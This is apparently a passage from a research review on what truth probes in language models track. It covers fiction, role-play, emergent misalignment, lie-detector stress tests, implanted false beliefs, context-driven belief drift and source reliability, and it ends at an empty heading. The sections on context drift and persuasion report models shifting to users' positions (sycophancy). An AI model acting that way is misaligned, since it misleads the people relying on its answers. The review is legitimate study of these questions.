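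Fine-tuning experiments suggest that the truth direction isn't tied to the actual world. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth direction on Qwen3-32B, using statements about cities and translations together with their negations, and applied it unchanged to copies of the model that had each learned one of four conflicting accounts of the world. In all 12 testable cases, negating a claim lowered its reading if the claim came from the copy's own account and raised it if the claim came from one of the other three. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that false facts implanted by further training register as true on standard probes, although probes fitted specifically to find them can still identify most of them. A truth probe seems to measure what a model has learned to treat as true. In an ordinary model, this usually matches the actual world, but only because most of the relevant text does.

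### Truth given the preceding text

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the text before a statement changes a probe's reading. In one test, they gave the model a description of a picture it couldn't see, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a statement such as "The children are wet". The model has no other information about these children, so only the description gives it grounds to treat the statement as true.

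For Llama 2 7B, a base model, one probe fitted without any descriptions seems to have responded to related words and not to what the text claimed. Its average reading was 0.50 for statements on their own, 0.67 after a supporting description and 0.31 after a contradicting one. We would expect these three readings from a model that represents whatever world a text narrates, but the reading was 0.71 when the text said that the supporting description was *incorrect*.

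On school science questions, the same kind of probe gave 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.59 after the text had denied them, so in this test the denial had some effect. In both tests, replacing the premises with random characters or unrelated sentences moved the reading about as far as the real premises did. Fitting the probe on examples that included premises roughly halved this effect.

These were small models from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may handle denials better. The experiment did show that the direction affects how a model processes a text. When Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of a premise towards "false", the readings for conclusions that followed from it fell by up to about ten percentage points.

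### Invented and fictional statements

Most truth probes classify every statement as either true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a third class for statements about things that exist neither in reality nor in fiction, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Across 16 models, ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified these statements as true or false. A new three-way probe separated them much better, and it also worked better on subjects that hadn't been used to fit it.

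Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, and concluded that truth and falsehood don't lie on a single line. A simpler explanation is that the model has one axis for truth and another for familiarity, with real cities high on the familiarity axis and invented ones low. A probe that separates true statements from all others would then give positive weight to both axes, while a probe for false statements would give positive weight to familiarity and negative weight to truth. If the weights were equal in size, the two directions would be at right angles, even though true and false are opposites on the truth axis.

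Familiarity is the subject of a follow-up by Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, also known as *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. It adds statements from fiction and compares these kinds:

| | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Surat is in India | Pentobarbital treats insomnia | A hoagy is an Italian sandwich |
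| False | Palembang is in the Dominican Republic | Zolpidem treats angina | A decalogue is an astronomer |
| Fictional | Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean | The Trump Virus treats Xenovirus Takis-B | A snozzberry is a berry |
| Invented | Norminsk is in Jamoates | Alumil treats reticers | A dostab is a scencer |

Dies and colleagues measured the average probability that a model assigned to the key words in each statement, to check that the fictional statements were more familiar than the invented ones. True and false statements generally had the highest probabilities, followed by fictional ones and then invented ones.

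To measure stability, they first fitted a probe to separate true statements from all the rest. Then they relabelled one of the other groups as true and fitted the probe again. A *retraction* is a true statement that the first probe accepted and the second rejected. If B is the set of true statements that the first probe accepted and B′ is the set that the second accepted, the retraction rate is

$$\rho = \frac{|B \setminus B'|}{|B|}$$

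An early version of the study, on 16 models, gives counts from which we can work out these rates:

| Group relabelled as true | Cities | Drugs | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 2.3% | 5.8% | 46.8% |
| Fictional | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| Fictional, only if right within the story | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Random activations | 2.0% | 1.2% | 3.8% |

Relabelling invented statements disturbed the probe far more than relabelling fictional ones. But the most striking figure, 46.8%, did not recur in a later version with 21 models, where the rates for probes were almost always below 10% and invented statements no longer stood out for cities.

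In the later version, Dies and colleagues also tested the models' answers. They put a list of statements in the prompt, presented as true, and checked whether a model still accepted true statements it had accepted without the list. A model often abandoned more of these true statements when the list contained invented statements than when it contained fictional ones.

The two probe fittings used the same model activations with different labels. Retractions therefore show how easily a straight boundary can group two kinds of statement together, given where they lie. They don't show that models hold their beliefs more firmly against fiction than against nonsense. Invented statements were close to both true and false ones, so they were hard to relabel without moving the boundary. Fictional statements were much further away. For cities, the average distance from true statements was 0.40 for false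 statements, 0.58 for invented ones and 2.28 for fictional ones.

That distance is the more interesting result and suggests that models represent fiction as a separate kind of material. The style of fictional names may contribute, but it probably isn't the main reason, because fictional cities were the furthest from the true statements even though their names had the most ordinary spelling of the three fictional groups. The experiment can't show whether the models represent fictional statements as true, since the labels used to train the first probe marked them as not true.

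### A graded measure of stability

In September 2026, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, proposed a measure that doesn't involve relabelling. A model may give equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also find "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible, which makes its belief about Oslo more fragile. Let X be all the statements that the model doesn't reject, according to a three-way probe. The stability of a belief P is the share of the other statements x in X for which P stays above a threshold t once x is given:

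$$\gamma(P) = \frac{|\{x \in X \setminus \{P\} : \Pr(P \mid x) > t\}|}{|X \setminus \{P\}|}$$

To estimate Pr(P | x), they ran each model on sentences of the form "Given x, P" and applied a probe. For a typical model among the 12 they tested, average stability was 0.88 for cities, 0.71 for drugs and 0.74 for words. In most cases, how strongly a model supported a statement without x explained less than half of the variation in stability. The same statements tended to be fragile across models.

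They also compared pairs of beliefs with equal support but different stability. When a simulated user disagreed three times, the model's confidence in the less stable belief changed more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject. The effects were small, typically one to three percentage points, and most of the confidence intervals included zero.

Most of these conditions should make no difference to a model with a single coherent record of the world, because the fact that Surat is in India has no bearing on where Oslo is. Low stability may therefore partly reflect the sensitivity to irrelevant text that Schouten and colleagues found. The study used invented statements but no fictional ones.

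### The same sentence inside and outside a story

A sharper test of the four views would take one probe, fitted on plain facts, and apply it to the same sentence in different settings. In the novel where Perth is the capital of Australia, "Canberra is the capital" could come from the narrator, from a character who is out of date, or from a character who is lying. Here is what each view predicts for the probe's reading:

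| | On its own | Narrator | Mistaken character | Lying character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual world | High | High | High | High |
| Narrated worlds | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Writers and their beliefs | High | Low | High | Low |
| What people say | High | Low | High if the story leads up to the remark | High if the story leads up to the remark |

A model could also represent several of these things at once, along different directions. Schouten and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhu and colleagues that used short stories in which a character might be mistaken. Linear probes could detect both whether a claim was true in the story and whether the character believed it. This fits the views that models represent narrated worlds or people's beliefs. But the researchers trained a separate probe for each property, so the study doesn't show which of the two an ordinary truth probe would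 track.

The fictional statements in Ying and colleagues' study are a closer test. Probes fitted on facts about the world could separate "Peter Pan can fly" from "Peter Pan cannot fly". This is compatible with the large distance that Dies and colleagues found between fictional and true statements, because a model could use one direction to separate true from false and another to separate fiction from fact. Results from lie detectors also hint at an overlap between truth in fiction and truth about the world. Of the 15 personas in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), a probe did worst on two fictional ones, a wizard from the Harry Potter books and a citizen of the Federation, though it still scored about 0.9 on both. The paper gives one possible explanation, that models store facts about well-known fictional worlds together with facts about the real one.

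"Peter Pan can fly" doesn't distinguish between the views. Ying and colleagues presented it as the answer to a request for a fact, so a model may treat it, like the sentence about Holmes and Baker Street, as short for "In the story, Peter Pan can fly". That longer sentence is true in the actual world, so a model with a single record of the actual world could treat the short one as true too. "Perth is the capital of Australia" is more useful because it has a well-known competing answer outside the novel. If a probe fitted on plain facts gave this sentence a low reading on its own and a high one in the novel, that would be evidence for narrated worlds, provided that random or unrelated text of the same length didn't raise the reading as much.

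## Whether playing a part changes what a model represents as true

Users often ask a model to speak as somebody else, such as a conspiracy theorist or Charles Darwin, and the model then makes claims that it would deny as an ordinary assistant. If the model always represents what is true in the actual world, playing a part should change its words but not its internal truth signal. If it represents what is true in the world of the text, or what the writer it is imitating believes, the signal should change too. Two studies from 2026 tested this with truth probes, and their main results appear to conflict.

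### Conversations that reversed a truth probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied Gemma 3 27B, an open assistant model from Google. They wrote yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". A linear probe then scored the activations at the answer. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, and a⁺ and a⁻ are the right and wrong answers, the *margin* is

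$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \left[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\right]$$

If the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 on the vacuum question, the question adds 5 to the margin. If the scores later change to −1 and 2, the question adds −3. A negative margin means the probe tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

The first test exposed a flaw in the probe. Lampinen and colleagues fitted it on questions with no preceding text, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two reversed answers. The margin on general science questions turned negative. The probe had probably learned to detect which answer the situation called for, which in an ordinary chat is the true one. For the later experiments, they fitted the probe on both ordinary and opposite-day questions and labelled all the answers by the facts, so that whether an answer followed the instructions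 no longer predicted its label.

Even this improved probe reversed during some conversations. One was a published exchange in which a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. Another was a role-play in which it praises the power of chakras, the body's energy centres in some Indian spiritual traditions, and ends by describing itself as a god. Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers presented the chatbot's lines as Gemma's own. By the end, the margin was negative for questions about the topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), while general science questions roughly kept theirs. Gemma's accuracy changed in a similar way:

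| Questions about | No preceding text | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 87% | 63% |
| Consciousness | 86% | 36% | – |
| Chakras | 78% | – | 0% |

The chakra result is more convincing than the consciousness result, because the "right" answers about a model's consciousness are open to dispute. Letting Gemma write its own side of the consciousness conversation made little difference.

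In another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the signal swung back and forth depending on which side was speaking. The signal also partly recovered when the researchers followed the chakra conversation with a single exchange in which the model criticises its earlier answers.

Openly fictional stories had a much weaker effect. In these tests, the user asked for a story, the model's turn contained one, and the questions came afterwards. A story about a civilisation inside the Sun hardly changed the signal. A story about a language model, also called Gemma, that becomes conscious changed it somewhat more, but far less than the conversation about consciousness did.

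The questions came after the story had ended, so this result is weaker evidence than it seems against the view that a model represents whatever world a text narrates. Someone who has just told a story about people in the Sun will normally answer about the actual Sun if a listener then asks whether anyone lives there. In the conversations, the role-play was still going on. The experiment therefore shows that a finished story has little influence on later questions, but not how the model represents the story's claims while telling it. Testing that would require a question from one inhabitant of the Sun to another.

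The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker shifts, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little reliable change. The smallest model may make less use of long contexts, so its steadier signal doesn't necessarily mean that it represents facts more robustly.

### Darwin and the aether

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, by Sturgeon, Africa and Black, used historical figures, because we know fairly well what they got wrong. For each figure, the researchers wrote four main kinds of statement. Here they are for Darwin in 1882:

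| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| False today | An aether carries light waves | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of statement in the top row. Both are false and cover similar topics, so they differ mainly in whether the character would believe them. The 15 characters were ten real people, from Herodotus to Richard Nixon, and five types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. Most of the tests used Llama 3.3 70B, with repeats on the smaller Qwen 3 8B.

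The researchers induced the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, described the character, the period and the limits of their knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life preceded the test, without naming the character.
- Ordinary fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers in character.
- *Open character training* trained the model to prefer answers that fit a short account of the character's worldview, and then to describe itself in character.

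For comparison, they also tested *emergent misalignment* after training on harmful medical advice. Emergent misalignment is the spread of bad behaviour to unrelated areas, which also followed training on insecure code.

They put the probe's readings on a scale where ordinary false statements average 0 and ordinary true ones average 1. They also had each model assert a false claim, then either challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. These are the results for Llama:

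| Training | Rise in the probe's reading | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary fine-tuning barely changed the probe's readings, even though the models answered as the right person 98% of the time. In one example from the researchers' summary, the fine-tuned Darwin asserts that the aether fills all of space. When challenged, he drops the claim but stays in character, confessing that he is no physicist and shouldn't have spoken with such certainty.

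A vague challenge is a weak test by itself. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that such challenges make a model's answers unstable without pushing them towards any particular alternative. But the fine-tuned characters stood by 65% of true statements that the character would have accepted, compared with 14% of the character's false beliefs, so the models still treated the two kinds of statement differently.

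The rows of the table aren't strictly comparable. The 0.12 for character training is how much more the readings rose for the character's false beliefs than for falsehoods the character would reject, whereas the other two figures are simple rises. The 0.28 also comes from different material, statements that deny atrocities or praise those responsible. Some of these, such as calling Hitler a visionary leader, are at least partly moral judgements. The same model's readings for ordinary false facts rose by only 0.01, so it hadn't stopped distinguishing true from false in general.

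Still, the amount of training doesn't explain why emergent misalignment had the larger effect. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on about 7,000 examples of either kind, playing Ada Lovelace raised the probe's reading by 0.17 and bad medical advice raised it by 0.44. Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction. The cosine between the old and new directions was 0.58 (1 means identical), compared with about 0.97 after ordinary fine-tuning. To check whether this rotation had produced the rise, the researchers applied the original model's probe unchanged, and the rise was even larger.

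### How far the two studies conflict

| | Lampinen and colleagues | Sturgeon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
| Part played | A chatbot with unusual views | A historical figure |
| How the part arises | Several turns of conversation | A prompt, biographical facts or training |
| What the probe scores | The model's own "Yes" or "No" | A statement in the user's message |
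| Main comparison | Right and wrong answers to one question | False statements before and after |

Part of the conflict disappears when we compare similar quantities. With a system prompt, raw scores at one layer of Llama fell for every kind of statement that Sturgeon and colleagues report. Scores fell by 1.61 points for truths the character would accept and by 1.88 for falsehoods the character would reject, but by only 0.91 for the character's false beliefs. The scores for the character's false beliefs therefore rose relative to the other two kinds. This shift is in the same direction as the one Lampinen and colleagues found, though it is not a reversal.

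The size of this shift depends heavily on the scoring. On a scale based on the distance between true and false statements of the period, the advantage of the character's false beliefs over other falsehoods grew by only 0.08 after ordinary fine-tuning. On Llama, some of the shift also came from text unrelated to the character. There, 32 questions about the character produced an advantage of 0.88 raw points, but questions about other historical figures produced 0.67, and neutral questions, such as those about Antarctica, produced 0.33. Schouten and colleagues had already found that irrelevant text changes the scores truth probes give. On Qwen, only questions about the character had a positive effect.

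The position of the statement could also matter. When a user tells a model playing Darwin that the aether carries light, the claim is in the user's turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues report that their results changed little when they moved the statements into the model's own turn, so position probably explains only a small part of the difference.

A real disagreement remains, because in Gemma the wrong answers overtook the right ones. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* helps here because it includes the same Gemma model. The researchers told each model to play a character, such as a staunch conspiracy theorist. Under the same prompt, they then inserted either the true answer the model had given as an ordinary assistant or the false one it had given in character. They measured how often a probe ranked a true answer above a false one, where guessing would score 0.5.

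On Llama, the readings of some existing probes shifted with the character, while others didn't. One probe's score fell from 0.90, when each answer came with its original prompt, to 0.33, while another's stayed at 0.90. Many of the probes had evidently learned to detect whether an answer followed instructions, since all but one of the existing probes scored below 0.5 when the right answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The exception had tended to give reversed readings in the other tests.

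The researchers then built a probe whose training examples included instructions to answer falsely, much like the opposite-day questions. It scored 0.98 on Llama and at least 0.90 on all three models, including Gemma 3 27B. Two probes with similar protection against the obedience problem therefore gave different results on the same model. The subject probably isn't the reason, since the characters included an astrologer and a "quantum manifestation" coach, whose views are close to those in the chakra conversation. A more likely reason is that each character received one short prompt and one question, whereas the chakra conversation contained a series of claims that Gemma had apparently already made. Running the newer probe on that conversation would test this explanation.

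### Role-play or changed belief

Lampinen and colleagues think role-play explains their results better than a change in the model's knowledge or beliefs does. They cite the quick swings during the argument and the similar effect of conversations the model hadn't written. Sturgeon and colleagues also think prompts and ordinary fine-tuning produce role-play, and in their summary they guess that models are "very good at pretending to be wrong". But they think emergent misalignment, and to some extent character training, changes what the model treats as true.

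Both groups therefore infer role-play from opposite evidence, one from a signal that moves easily and the other from a signal that hardly moves. A probe's reading alone can't settle whether a model is playing a part or has changed what it represents as true. We also need to know what happens when the part ends.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares two cases in which Google's Gemini took on another identity. When Gemini was playing a character in an elaborate scenario, telling it that it could stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. When a system prompt told it that it was Qwen, another company's model, it was very hard to get it to say otherwise. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. The paper suggests that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about its identity, which seems reasonable because a model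 has little other evidence about its own name in a conversation. *Did you lie?* (2026), which tests lie detectors, accepts that some role-play prompts may likewise make a model sincerely adopt a false belief, in which case its answer isn't a lie.

The argument between two copies is the most informative experiment for comparing the four views. The copies share a conversation, and presumably a world, but disagree about a fact in it. The model's reading of that fact should change with the speaker if it represents speakers' beliefs, but not if it represents only the narrated world. But the view that models represent writers does not easily explain the Darwin results. A model that had taken on Darwin's beliefs should also treat continental drift as less true, yet prompting and ordinary fine-tuning didn't lower the scores of such modern truths any more than those of truths the character would accept.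 Only character training did, and only according to a probe refitted to the trained model.

Someone who thinks the model represents only one world can point out that a conversation doesn't alter the model's parameters. Any information they contain about chakras is still there, which would explain why a single self-critical exchange moved the signal back. On this account, the probe detects a temporary record of what is treated as true in the conversation. That is possible, but it gives up the prediction that the truth signal doesn't change during role-play.

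### Beliefs that drift as context builds up

Models' positions can also change when nobody asks them to play a character. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models about moral dilemmas and whether they would answer risky requests, had pairs of models debate these questions for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions and Claude 4 Sonnet changed 24.9%. GPT-5 changed 72.7% when another model used factual information to persuade it.

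Reading had a smaller effect. After reading political texts of up to 80,000 words, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its positions on political questions and GPT-5 changed 13.5%. When GPT-5 instead researched the topics on the web, it changed only 1.7%. Geng and colleagues suggest that it changed fewer positions because the research software passed on short excerpts and summaries.

Geng and colleagues also checked whether particular arguments were responsible for the changes. For a few texts, they blanked out up to 200 of the sentences closest to each political question. In this test, Grok 4 changed 90% of its positions after reading the complete conservative texts and 83–90% after reading them with those sentences blanked out. They conclude that the general framing matters more than specific information. This would fit a model that infers what kind of person is speaking and answers accordingly. But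 200 sentences are only around 5% of a text that long, so many relevant passages could have remained.

These were mostly questions of opinion, so a model could change its position without getting any fact wrong. Geng and colleagues also measured only answers and actions, not activations, so we can't tell whether a truth probe's output would have changed along with the answers.

Changes of this kind can be sudden. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) applies the same kind of updating as the persona selection model to examples in the context. In a simple version, a persona starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000 and each example doubles its odds, which raises its probability to about 3% after five examples, 51% after ten and 97% after fifteen. Biographical questions had a somewhat similar effect in the study of historical figures, where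 Llama took on the character's identity in 0.3% of answers after four questions, 25% after ten and 50% after 32. Results varied widely around that average. Llama adopted the identities of famous figures in 80–100% of cases but never adopted those of some obscure ones.

A longer context doesn't always cause more drift. In *AMEL* (2026), a model judged an item after 5 to 50 earlier judgements, 90% of which had gone the same way, and the influence of those judgements stayed about the same as their number grew. What the user wants may matter more than the length of the context. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) sampled 300 five-turn conversations, and the model kept the same position throughout in only 31.5% of them. When the simulated user argued for one side, the model started with a different position and ended on the user's side 44% of the time.

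## Whether models learn more from reliable sources

A model could favour reliable sources in two ways. During training, it could learn more from an encyclopaedia than from a forum post that contradicts it. When both texts are in its prompt, it could base its answer on the encyclopaedia. A model could do one without the other, because training changes its parameters and a prompt doesn't.

The training effect would be more surprising. An ideal predictor benefits from inferring who is reliable only because this helps it predict what each source will write next, and a network can predict a forum's claims well without using them outside the forum. The network learns more from reliable sources only if training on an encyclopaedia article changes its answers elsewhere more than training on a forum post does.

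### An experiment with random tags

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) looked for this effect in the base model Pythia-2.8B. For each of 4,000 famous people, they wrote six questions, such as what the person did and where they lived. In nearly all the questions, they replaced the person's name with a random alias.

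Many aliases also had a definition, such as "xyz Cleopatra", in a separate document. Each definition began with one of two *tags*, random strings of six characters. Definitions always matched the answers about their alias if they had the reliable tag, and never did if they had the unreliable one. The strings had no prior meaning, so the model could learn which tag to rely on only by connecting definitions with answers in other documents.

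| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| First stage: definition | xyz is Cleopatra | abc is Socrates |
| First stage: question and answer | What did xyz do? Queen | Where did abc live? UK |
| Second stage: definition only | bgn is Darwin | qwe is Curie |
| Test | What did bgn do? | What did qwe do? |

The second stage of training introduced new aliases and contained no questions. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically clear over 20 runs, and nothing in the second stage rewarded it. The training loss was almost the same for both kinds of definition, so the model had learned to predict them about equally well but made more use of those with the reliable tag.

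Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because ordinary training produced it. They say that, to their knowledge, this is the first unambiguous demonstration of it. The effect became noticeable in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and was stronger in larger ones, presumably because a model must have learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK before it can detect that the definition of "abc" is unreliable.

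They also varied how often the tags matched the facts. When each tag matched them half the time, the model ignored the tags. When each matched them 95% of the time, the model relied on the tags even against the evidence, and absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct ones with the unreliable tag.

One result doesn't fit the idea that models simply learn more from reliable sources. When the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, it did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen before than on those with the reliable tag. They couldn't explain this. Perhaps the first stage of training made the model learn less from definitions with either familiar tag, and much less from those with the unreliable one. When the researchers combined all the training in one stage, the model did best on definitions with the reliable tag.

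### How ordinary training could produce the effect

One explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of a document's loss is the direction in which a change to the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. Let g_d be the gradient for a definition, g_q the gradient for a question about the same person, φ the angle between them and η the step size. A simple training step on the definition then changes the loss on the question by about

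$$\Delta L_q \approx -\eta\, g_d \cdot g_q = -\eta\, |g_d|\,|g_q| \cos\varphi$$

The better the gradients for a definition and its question line up, the more the definition helps with the question. After the first stage, before the model had trained on any of the new definitions or their questions, their gradients lined up better when the definitions had the reliable tag. These gradients also seemed to be longer, which by this formula helps further.

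The reason the first stage has this result is less clear. Training on small random batches is thought to favour parameters at which the gradients of different examples point in similar directions. Consistent with this, the effect weakened as Krasheninnikov and colleagues increased the batch size, but the model's general performance also fell.

Another explanation is that the model stores the two kinds of definition in different places and learns to retrieve only from the place that holds the reliable ones. If it also stored each definition's source, a probe might detect that information when the model answers a question. But a linear probe on the model's activations couldn't identify which tag had come with the alias, so the model probably wasn't retrieving the source and then using it to judge the definition. However, the probe succeeded when the alias came before the tag in the definitions,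 so this result depends on word order.

"Reliable" in this experiment means only that a source agrees with the question-and-answer pairs. If those pairs had all been false, the model would presumably have learned more from the source that agreed with them. The experiment also used only artificial data, with tags that were far more consistent than any real website.

A plain-language warning may have less effect than these tags did. In one test, *Believe It or Not* added notices to training documents warning that the contents were false. The notices weakened the resulting beliefs only when the claims were egregiously false, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. The paper suggests that a model best resists such training when it can attribute the text to a persona that doesn't tell the truth.

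### Source labels in pre-training

Developers could give a model better clues by putting the website's name in front of each document. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) found support for this by training networks on invented biographies and measuring how many bits of biographical fact each network stored per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text was "junk", the networks stored about 20 times less of the useful material than they did without junk, even though they saw each useful fact 100 times in both cases. Putting a special token in front of every useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. Even with the token, the networks needed to see each useful fact 300 times to store as much as they did after 100 times without junk.

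However, the junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people. These biographies weren't false, but each person came up so seldom that the networks learned almost nothing about them. The token therefore marked facts that were worth memorising because they would come up again, and it would have helped just as much if those facts had been false.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested source labels on real web text. For the first 90% of training, they put the name of each document's website, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. For the last 10%, they left the names out so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched one trained without labels on 240 billion.

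Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, compared kinds of label on a model of similar size. They used full page addresses and found a saving of 40%, but couldn't reproduce the benefit of Gao and colleagues' two-step recipe. Here are average scores from both studies on standard question sets, with five worked examples in each prompt and no source label:

| Label during training | Gao and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
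|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Website or page address | 56.7 | 47.8 |
| A random string for each website | 56.7 | – |
| Topic, or topic and format | 56.6 | 46.7 |
| Score for educational quality | – | 46.6 |

The gains are small, and Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. The advantage Fan and colleagues reported nearly disappeared without the worked examples (46.9 against 46.7).

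### Whether a label teaches reliability or only style

The quality score made no difference, though it should have been among the most useful labels if labels helped by separating reliable pages from unreliable ones. This evidence is limited, because the score measures how educational a page is, not how accurate, and Fan and colleagues' corpus had already been filtered for educational pages. In Gao and colleagues' study, short topic labels such as "technology leader biography" worked about as well as website names, although they contain little information about who wrote a page or whether it is accurate. Full page addresses may help partly because they often contain the page's title.

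The random strings are harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues conclude that labels work mainly by grouping documents. A model could still learn which groups are accurate, as Pythia did with its random tags, but it could equally learn which are chatty or technical.

Gao and colleagues' model also answered differently depending on the label in the prompt. On a set of common-sense questions without worked examples, it scored 54.7% with no label, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts. If the model had linked 4chan with falsehood, we might expect a drop of more than 1.1 points. The trivia site's advantage could come from format, since its pages presumably contain many short factual answers.

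Labels can also make a model worse at continuing unlabeled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, generated text from 32 artificial grammars and trained some networks with labels that identified the grammar. Half of these networks' training documents had no labels, and neither did the tests. Given the first five tokens of a sequence, a network trained without labels continued it grammatically 81% of the time, while one trained with full labels never did. With 25 tokens, they did about equally well. The network trained with labels did worse on short openings because, as a probe showed, it had hardly any information at that point about which grammar was in use. It had apparently learned to rely on the label instead of working out the source from the text.

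Most prompts carry no label, so a model has to infer from a few lines whether the writer is reliable. Training with labels might make it worse at this.

None of these four studies put contradictory claims on different websites, so they can't show whether a model learns more from the accurate sites. A direct test would put a claim on sites with a record of accuracy and the opposite claim on sites with a record of errors, equally often and in the same style. The researchers would then ask the model about the claim without naming a source. If it gave the accurate sites' version, and did so more often when its training text had included labels, then it would have learned something about reliability from the labels.

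### Conflicting sources in a prompt

*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) tested whether assistants prefer trustworthy documents in a prompt. GPT-4o wrote the documents, which described invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of seven sources, from the Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unattributed rants. Each document came with a web address or was marked as having an unknown source. The prompts also contained unrelated web pages and an instruction to disregard untrustworthy sources.

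The table shows how often three models failed when the unreliable document was fan fiction. GPT-4o answers directly, while the other two reason at length before answering.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline to answer when only the story has the answer | 99.8% | 71.3% | 99.8% |
| Give Britannica's figure when the story has another | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Keep the story's claims out of a summary | 29.5% | 6.7% | 48.7% |

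No model consistently preferred the more reliable source. The middle row shows that models can tell the sources apart, and all of them could identify the more reliable ones when asked, but they often failed to use this distinction. In one summary, Gemini wrote that fan fiction isn't a factual source and later included a grant programme that only the story mentioned.

The top row makes the models look slightly worse than they should. Novelists borrow many facts from the actual world, so a story that gives an agency's budget is some evidence about the budget, though weak. Still, the models were instructed to answer only when confident and to use only clearly trustworthy sources.

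Style seems to have helped the models resolve the contradictions. Ahdritz and Kleiman repeated that task with 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from an unreliable site, after inserting a made-up detail such as the colour of somebody's shirt. Gemini's failure rate rose from an average of 9.3% on the artificial documents to 24.0%, and GPT-4o's from 20.3% to 28.8%. Real news articles resemble each other more than Britannica resembles a forum rant, so the models had fewer clues to reliability besides the address. Gemini often answered that it didn't know, while describing Reuters as more trustworthy.

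### The name of a source and the number of repetitions

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) removed style altogether by presenting conflicting facts about invented people and things in plain tables. They attributed each table to an invented source and measured how much this changed a model's probabilities. The source's name alone affected all 13 open models they tested. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users, and all of them tended to favour newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers.

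Repetition had a stronger effect. When a table from a social media user appeared twice and the government's table once, every model switched to the user's version. The average shift was 30 percentage points when both copies came from one user and 34 when they came from two. But when a single table was attributed to both users, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's version. The models evidently responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources.

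An ideal reader would do the opposite. Suppose that a government agency is right 90% of the time, that each user is right 60% of the time, and that one of two conflicting versions must be true. If two independent users contradict the agency with the same version, the odds are (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, for theirs and 0.9/0.1, or 9, for the agency's, so the agency's version is four times as likely. If both copies come from the same user, the second adds no evidence, and the agency's version is six times as likely.

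Telling the models to consider credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. Schuster and colleagues had more success fine-tuning a small Gemma model to give the same answers with and without the repeated table. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this removed nearly four-fifths of the repetition effect, and it also worked for types of source that weren't in the fine-tuning data. Models can therefore learn to discount copies, but ordinary training didn't teach these models to do it reliably.

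### How a speaker's wording sways a model

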